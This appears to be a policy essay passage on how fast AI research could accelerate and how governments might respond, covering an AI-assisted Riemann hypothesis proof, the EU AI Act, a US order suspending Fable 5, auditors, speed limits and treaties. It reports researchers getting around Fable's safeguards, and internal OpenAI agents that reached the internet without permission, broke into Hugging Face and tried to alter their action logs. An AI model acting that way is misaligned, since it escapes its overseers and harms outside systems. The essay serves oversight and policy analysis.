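One of Byrnes's examples has since gone out of date. *Foom & Doom 1* used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable discovery can stay out of reach, because it still had no proof despite a million-dollar prize. "I guess it's hard", Byrnes wrote, adding that the proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Alpöge and Claude had a proof by mid-November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified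 it on November 21.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's timeline, which starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still for a solution around 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

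The proof is evidence against the idea that language models can't go far beyond existing human knowledge, because no human knew how to prove the hypothesis. Alpöge chose the direction and saw which two ideas to combine, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Byrnes had predicted that language models would remain research aids, like Google or a programming library, but that no longer describes their role in mathematics well.

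His broader claim survives, partly because he had already changed it. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that language models would "plateau" and instead compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess but not at everything else. He said language models lack the ability to keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts for years. A model can hold new ideas in its context window, the text it can use at one time, but he thinks lasting progress requires changing the weights. He expects that a model that retrained itself on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and gradually get worse.

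Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a data centre for a hundred years with no new data. He doubts that they would invent whole new fields of knowledge, as humans have. The proof doesn't test this, because it came from six weeks of work with an expert mathematician. But it does count against his remark, from about the same time, that language models are much better at tasks that take people minutes or hours than at tasks that take weeks or months.

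Mathematics may also be a special case because a computer can check the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including better AI. Byrnes's example of something language models can't do is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. There is no quick test for that, and a proof about prime numbers is little evidence of whether language models could do it.

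The episode partly supports the point of Byrnes's example. A problem that had been open for 167 years was solved within weeks, and the forecasters were wrong by about nine years. It is less clear whether the proof is elegant. The first version was 17 million lines long, and a shortened one, posted five days after the release, had 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, but the November 22 draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

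Claude's role also makes it more plausible that language models could help find the new algorithm, perhaps sooner than Byrnes expected. If his computing estimate is right, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have run 170,000 training experiments at once, each on ten H100s. But if early versions of the algorithm look useless, as he also believes, the models would get little feedback on whether they were getting closer, and much less than a proof checker provides.

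Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares whether people or language models make the discovery, because he is mainly worried about what follows. Who makes it matters more to a government. If language-model agents found the algorithm inside a large AI company, staff or inspectors with access to the company's research might learn of it before the resulting AI became superintelligent. A few academics with ten rented chips would be much harder to spot, even if they had already published part of the method.

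## How fast governments can act

Before a government can slow a takeoff, it has to notice it, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Together, these delays must be shorter than the response window:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{enforce}} < \text{response window}$$

Suppose a company's internal tests show the first credible sign of a takeoff on 1 March, and an order to stop will no longer work after 1 June, 92 days later. If officials learn of the tests after 60 days and take another 20 to agree on an order, the company has 12 days left to comply. Learning of the tests on the first day would add 60 days to that margin, compared with 20 for deciding instantly.

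### Acting too early or too late

A government can also act before it understands the problem. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

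One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood smog and congestion, they had built suburbs that depended on driving.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. But people took decades to discover the mistakes they had made with cars, and a software takeoff might leave only a few months in which people know enough to act and acting still helps.

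### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months later, according to the law firm Cooley. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind today's chatbots. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations.

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that date, an amending law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU wanted technical standards to be ready before enforcement began. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in other regulated products. Companies with stand-alone high-risk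 systems now have 40 months from the Act's entry into force to comply, slightly longer than it took to make the law.

The amending law passed much faster. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission presented it in November 2025, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal about eight months later, on 24 July 2026. The approaching August deadline probably sped it up. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law also prohibits more uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, so the EU can evidently add rules in eight months as well as delay them.

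### Four and a half hours in June 2026

The US Commerce Department acted much faster but much more narrowly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and the government heard about their report.

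Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a greeting every minute, and the script got its first error at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the order.

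The department could act this quickly because it was using powers it already had, or at least believed it had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that American export law lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, which they had done fairly regularly with chips bound for China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had no interagency review and didn't need one.

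The department also knew which company to write to. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The company ran the models on servers where it could switch off access. Because Fable was already on sale, people outside Anthropic could test it and report a problem.

Governments would have few of these advantages in a takeoff inside a company. The June order also reportedly covered who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could train new ones, so the company's American researchers could have kept working on a successor the entire time.

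The order's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three earlier opinions, which are still on its website, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it didn't clearly have that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Another company might have asked a judge to block it on the first day.

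The order may also have been a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that the government's own testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Dealing with the consequences took much longer than issuing the order. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to give federal authorities early access to future models.

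| | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and deciding | 39 months from proposal to law | 3 days from release to order |
| Enforcing | Another 40 months before companies must comply | 4.5 hours |
| Changing course | 8 months to pass the postponement | 18 days to lift the controls |

The first row flatters the EU, because it leaves out the years of discussion before the Commission's proposal.

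Governments can sometimes act without a formal order. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. But Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this approach a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without spelling out the rules. A company that can't predict the next intervention has a reason to tell the government less.

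### Delays measured in AI progress

A delay matters more when AI is improving faster. If AI progresses at twice its earlier pace, it will advance as much in 39 months, the time it took to make the AI Act, as it would have in about six and a half years at the old rate. At ten times the earlier pace, it will advance as much as it would have in about 33 years.

| Delay | Actual time | Progress at twice the earlier pace | Progress at ten times the earlier pace |
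|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance with the June order | 4.5 hours | 9 hours | 2 days |
| Lifting of the June controls | 18 days | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| EU postponement law | 8 months | 16 months | Nearly 7 years |
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 6.6 years | 33 years |

The last figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. Davidson and Houlden expected software on a fixed stock of chips to reach its limits after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. At ten times that pace, a software takeoff would probably end long before the 39 months were up.

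Whether a kind of measure is fast enough depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The table below optimistically assumes that officials notice the takeoff on its first day and that the measure would still work on the last day.

| Measure | Rough time needed | Takeoff of three months | Takeoff of one year | Takeoff of five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order to one company, under existing powers | Hours to weeks | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible, with time to correct mistakes |
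| New executive programme | About 2 months or more | Only just | Feasible | Feasible |
| Statute | 8 to 39 months in the two EU cases, plus time to comply | Only as an emergency law | Only if it passes as fast as the EU's postponement | Feasible if companies must comply early |
| Treaty | Usually several years | Only if almost everything is ready | Unlikely | Feasible |

The estimate for a new executive programme comes from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, before the dispute over Fable. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing advanced models, and they finished on time. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the order was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. Even this quick programme therefore took at least ten weeks from draft to finished system.

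Five years may be too short for new laws to take effect. The AI Act became law within five years of being proposed, but its postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Chemical Weapons Convention took even longer. Countries began signing it in January 1993, after many years of negotiation, and it entered into force in April 1997.

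Executive action is easier to undo than a statute or a treaty. President Biden ordered leading AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, writes that Trump cancelled the order within hours of returning to office. A country that relied on such orders during a long takeoff could lose its whole policy at the next election.

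### Progress that officials can't see

In a fast takeoff, governments could take longer to notice what was happening than to decide on a response and enforce it. The June order concerned a product on public sale, but if the important progress happened inside a company, officials would depend heavily on what the company told them.

US federal rules require companies to report very little. Under Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using them as the basis for a compulsory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that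 a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of how well they can hack. An AI that was excellent at AI research but only average at hacking might not be covered. The order also ties early access to a planned release, so that provision doesn't apply to a model that a company intends to use only internally.

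The government might ask for more under the finished framework, but outsiders can't check. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In October it was still unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration had agreed to terms with a non-profit that sued for the documents, but it then declined to hand over the key ones, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

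California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closer to covering internal progress. It requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default. The developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

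| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | What officials could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | None | Any model the company doesn't submit |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk assessments; critical incidents | Usually every 3 months; 15 days or 24 hours | Changes between summaries |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; serious incidents | 2 weeks for new models | Models that stay inside the company |

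A three-month takeoff that began just after one of California's quarterly summaries could be over before the next. Each company writes its own summary. Faster research is not an "incident" under the law, so if a company's automated researchers became ten times as productive without hurting anyone or deceiving their developers, the company might have nothing urgent to report. The public would learn even less, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law.

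The EU's two-week deadline is shorter, but the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it generally excludes earlier research and testing. An American company that used a powerful new model only to improve its successors could therefore have little to report to the EU.

State rules may also be fragile. The law firm Lathrop GPM says the June order builds on a December 2025 order that aimed to have federal policy override state AI laws.

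A company's willingness to publicise its progress could change too. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written around the launch of GPT-5, found that most researchers thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Investors reward visible technical leads, so hiding a better model is expensive. Ege Erdil said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." His claim now looks wrong, because OpenAI has since proved its Navier–Stokes result with a model it had not released. In the same article, Davidson suggests that secrecy would become more attractive once internal systems were producing most of a company's research progress, because releasing them would help its rivals.

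Even with full access, governments would take time to notice an acceleration. METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic came out about a year after the acceleration it measured had begun, and it still gave a wide range for the size of that acceleration. In the growth equation for the feedback loop, the first six months look much the same whether the process later fizzles out or explodes.

Inspectors would also have far too much to read. Lermen (2026) calculates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 1,000 people reading full time can read about 600 million words a week. At that rate, they would need roughly three years to read the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated in 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Assuming much faster agents, Lermen estimates that 10,000 of them would write about 10,000 times as much each day as the 1,000 people could read.

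Officials could learn a lot about whether research is speeding up from a few reliable figures on internal test scores and research compute, without reading everything the agents write. But to find out whether the agents were doing something dangerous, officials would need AI to summarise the work and would have to trust the summaries. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking an automated process once its first few results turn out fine.

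### Whether institutions can speed up

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that faster technology doesn't make institutions faster. If inventions arrive ten times as quickly while people think and meet at their usual speed, the effect is like keeping the old pace of invention but having everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They illustrate this by squeezing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

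Some government delays have little to do with how long officials need to think. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If progress were ten times faster, what used to take five months would happen in those 15 days.

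Elections have fixed schedules too. A one-year takeoff that started at a random time would have about a three-in-four chance of falling entirely within one US presidential term, in which case voters could not choose a president in response to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think negotiating treaties and building institutions could take years, even with help from superintelligence.

AI could also make governments quicker and wiser. An AI with a good record of forecasts could give ministers earlier warning, and AI advisers could predict a policy's effects before anyone tried it. AI diplomats might help rival countries reach deals that human negotiators would miss. The AIs could examine each side's secrets, work out a compromise, and then keep only the agreement.

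These tools would help most if they sped up the slowest part of a response. The AI Act took 39 months because the European Parliament and 27 national governments had to agree on it, so an AI that could draft a statute in minutes would not have removed the main delay. Negotiation tools might shorten that stage if politicians trusted them, but trust takes time to earn. A government might also have to pay for access to the best AI adviser from the same company it was trying to regulate.

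Governments have acted faster in crises, even without AI to help them. Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The House had rejected an earlier version four days before, and share prices fell sharply that afternoon, which made the danger of waiting hard to ignore. An AI takeoff might come with no such warning. Share prices could even rise, since investors would probably welcome a sudden improvement in a company's models.

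Governments can also negotiate treaties quickly. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it entered into force that October. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three governments the year before, and they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. An agreement to limit research inside data centres would depend on inspections from the start.

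## Measures that could be prepared in advance

Governments could act during a takeoff of a few months only if they had done most of the work beforehand. The quick test-ban negotiations of 1963 likewise followed years of talks.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, sets out what that work might be. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, and Christoph Winter of Cambridge wrote it with 20 others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) points out in *The window for action may close*, so the paper doesn't commit their employers.

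Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, and returns to research stayed in line with recent estimates, progress could be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They concede that shortages of chips or data could prevent this, but want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in.

### Auditors inside the companies

An embedded auditor would stay at an AI company permanently, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic as a guest. The auditor would see test results for unreleased models, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Chan and colleagues compare this arrangement with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and with the office that supervises national banks.

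They also suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Companies would report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would help settle Tadepalli's argument about how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from research compute.

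Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators and has since begun working with some. Also in September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company can therefore still withdraw an auditor's access, which gives the auditor a reason to soften criticism.

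Governments also need people who can understand what the auditors send them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, and Anthropic spends more than that amount on computing and infrastructure in a day.

### Safety conditions and an off switch

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents built a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

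After an incident like this, a safety condition could bar a company from expanding its automated research until it showed its monitoring worked. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some tests and research on networks with no outside connection. Both measures slow the company down, and isolation doesn't suit a model that must serve customers.

The proposed off switch is a procedure for pausing particular research jobs. A government, a company and its data-centre operators would agree in advance who can order a pause and what evidence the order requires, so that they could stop one group of agents without cutting off every customer. But the operator must be able to tell research jobs from other work, and stopping one data centre would not stop copies of the agents running elsewhere.

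A government could also misuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. Published criteria and fast court review would make this harder, but if courts suspended an order while reviewing it, the government could run out of time to respond.

### Rules that take effect at a threshold

Legislators could decide beforehand what happens when AI research reaches a certain speed. In the earlier example with a 92-day response window, officials took 60 days to notice the takeoff and 20 to decide, leaving 12 days for the company to comply.

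| Preparation | Days left to comply |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Automatic rule | 32 |
| Auditors who report on the first day | 72 |
| Both | 92 |

In this example, auditors gain more time than the automatic rule does. The rule also needs auditors, or some other trustworthy source of data, to work.

Suppose a law stops automated research when measured progress exceeds twice the old rate. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a typical error of about 17 percent. With errors that large, a company whose true rate is 1.6 times the old rate has an 8 percent chance of triggering the rule in any one test. If it is tested every three months and the errors are independent, it has a 29 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A company whose true rate is 2.5 times the old rate has an 8 percent chance of passing a test it should fail.

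Requiring two high results in a row would reduce the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 2 percent. But confirming a real takeoff would take another three months, and the takeoff might be over by then.

Repeated tests don't correct an error they all share, such as a wrong assumption about how hard the benchmarks are. A law would have to pick one method, and companies might then learn to keep the official number low. Chan and colleagues don't specify the thresholds and admit that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "red line" for a limit that should trigger a big response, but finds researchers divided on the risks and timelines, so it would be hard to agree on where to put one.

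A graduated rule seems more practical. Crossing a low threshold could bring in more auditors, which would do little harm if the alarm were false, and only a much higher threshold would stop research. The law would also need to specify who enforces it and what a company must show to restart research. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of an OpenAI proposal for AI regulation, describing its list of obligations as really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

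### Amodei's call for slower development

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites as reasons AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in that incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

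Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes embedded evaluators first, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies can't do all of this alone, because some agreements between them would be legally difficult without government support.

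AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies increasingly see a need to slow down, but each risks falling behind if it does so alone. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

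*Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic creates some of the pressure itself, because its race towards superintelligence leads others to race.

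### A speed limit

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, which would require a reliable measure of ability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included a speed limit among five principles for a law, and Anthropic adopted a simple version based mainly on elapsed time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research to make future models more capable.

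Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's own wait could become longer over time.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a takeoff from its dangerous end. Six 14-day waits, one per generation, would add 12 weeks. Legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

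A wait matters more when each generation takes less time to build, because no cycle of the feedback loop can be shorter than the wait. The table shows the fastest case from the growth equation, where $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, with a wait added before every doubling.

| Wait before each doubling | Software 1,000 times better | Software 1,000,000 times better | Time between them |
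|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 14 | Month 16 | Less than 8 weeks |
| 14 days | Month 19 | Month 25 | 6 months |
| 60 days | Month 34 | Month 55 | 21 months |
| 90 days | Month 44 | Month 75 | 31 months |

A 90-day wait might slow an intelligence explosion enough for a legislature to respond. The calculation overstates the delay, however, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. A company could keep using its previous model, or fit several doublings into one generation. It could also argue that a slightly improved model doesn't advance the frontier. Auditors would have to check which model did which work.

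Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh.

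### Limits on computing power

Computing hardware is easier to monitor than software research. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree to limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. The largest sites are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a large power supply.

But a software intelligence explosion would, by definition, use chips that already exist. A cap on new data centres would do little to slow it unless a shortage of experiment compute holds back progress even with extra researchers. In that case, the cap would slow progress a lot, but a software explosion would also be least likely.

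A limit on research compute would address the loop more directly, but only a deep cut would slow research much. Halving compute would still leave research at about 70 percent of its pace, by the formula used earlier for experiments with human teams.

Enforcing a limit on the computing power used for AI experiments is harder than counting data centres, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and test a new algorithm in the afternoon. Inspectors would need records of the jobs run on the chips and ways to check those records. A company could also hide experiments among its customers' work.

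Limits on training runs also weaken as software improves. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. A legal run could match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years if software becomes three times as efficient every year, or after 2.7 years if it becomes ten times as efficient. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would affect universities, hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

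### Plan A and verified agreements

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments intervene and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this proposal "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A depends on a joint regulatory regime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The extra years are meant for solving alignment and keeping the transition reversible.

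Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor. A substantial chance of disaster would be enough to justify some delay, so the plan doesn't depend on the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, which critics who want faster progress reject.

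An agreement requires each country to believe that the other is complying. Inspectors could start by comparing chip sales with declared data centres and checking power use. They could then rerun a sample of the computing jobs in a company's records to see whether the results match. Rerunning jobs would catch some false records but wouldn't find undeclared chips. It could also expose trade secrets or military work unless the inspectors used equipment that both governments trusted.

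Spreading power across more companies and countries would reduce the danger that one of them dominates the rest, but it would also give inspectors more places to check. A small group of approved developers would be easier to inspect but much more powerful, so the plan can't fully avoid both problems.

So far the two countries have agreed on much less. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Chan and colleagues recommend similar confidence-building measures, along with research on verification and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A hotline might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it can't verify anything.

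### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes an approach called "mutual assured AI malfunction", which relies on threats instead of trust. If one country tried to achieve AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any country from trying.

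The approach needs no treaty, and intelligence agencies and armed forces already have many of the necessary tools. It could also give rivals a reason to negotiate, since inspections are less burdensome than living with the threat of sabotage.

Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison because a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. With AI, a country would have to act before the dangerous system was finished, based on what its spies could learn about software inside a rival's company. METR had access to Anthropic's staff and data, and its estimate still had a wide interval. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less information, and a false alarm could start a war.

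Sabotage might also gain little time if the weights or methods had already been copied to other sites. A government that expected an attack could hide its project or speed it up. Chan and colleagues want countries to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter each other, partly to avoid unexpected escalation. I think that is worth doing even for governments that dislike the idea, because officials may be considering sabotage anyway.

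### A ban on research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think any race to superintelligence using present methods would kill everyone, whoever won. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international ban on developing it. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more powerful AI techniques should be illegal. They would restrict research as well as chips because better algorithms let people do more with the chips they are allowed to keep.

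Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the position into a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would halt dangerous advances, including the development of much better chatbots, while preserving access to current, safe AI applications such as today's chatbots.

Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. If advanced AI could prevent a twentieth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, each year of delay would result in 3 million preventable deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. So the disagreement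 is mostly about whether a ban would reduce the risk at all.

A ban on research toward superintelligence could push that research into secret military projects. It could also collapse after ten years, when the world would have more chips, and set off a sudden race to use them. Enforcing it would require an authority with enormous power over who may own computers and what scientists may publish. Anyone who wanted to control AI for themselves would be tempted to take over that authority.

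Even a chip limit that strict might not prevent Steven Byrnes's scenario. If training took 2 × 10²² operations, as he guesses, eight H100s could finish it in about two weeks. The ban on publishing would then matter more than the limit on chips, but the relevant discovery might come from a brain researcher who had never worked on AI.

### Takeoffs of years, of months and on a few chips

The table assumes that governments have started preparing but have not yet seen a takeoff.

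| Measure | Takeoff of several years | Takeoff of a few months | Takeoff on a few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors and reporting | Useful | Useful if auditors are already inside | Only if an audited company makes the discovery |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days between generations | Useful | Useful if already law; could lengthen the takeoff | Little use against an unknown developer |
| Option to halt research jobs | Useful | Useful if officials and operators have practised | Only if officials know where the chips are |
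| Cap on new data centres | Slows progress if compute matters a lot | Too slow | No effect |
| Limit on research compute | Useful, but weakens as software improves | Only if monitoring already works | Too coarse |
| Plan A | Possible | Only if inspections have already begun | Fails once the method spreads |
| Deterrence | Possible, with repeated chances of a false alarm | Only if spies notice in time | No obvious target |
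| Ban on research | Possible, but hard to maintain | Only if already in force | Might delay the discovery; weak afterwards |

If a takeoff lasted several years, governments could try most of these measures and correct their mistakes, but if it lasted months, they would have to rely on whatever was already in force. Auditors, waiting periods and an agreed way to halt research require agreement from fewer governments than a treaty does, and a country can start with the companies on its own territory. But a country acting alone has to worry about rivals abroad. Amodei wants export controls on chips to hold China back in the meantime.

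None of these measures is reliable for a takeoff on a few chips. Chan and colleagues also recommend preparations that don't depend on finding the developer, such as better medical defences against engineered viruses and emergency plans for losing control of AI. These would also help against many weaker systems, so governments would not have wasted their effort if the takeoff were slow. But they might not stop a superintelligence. The paper notes that a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.
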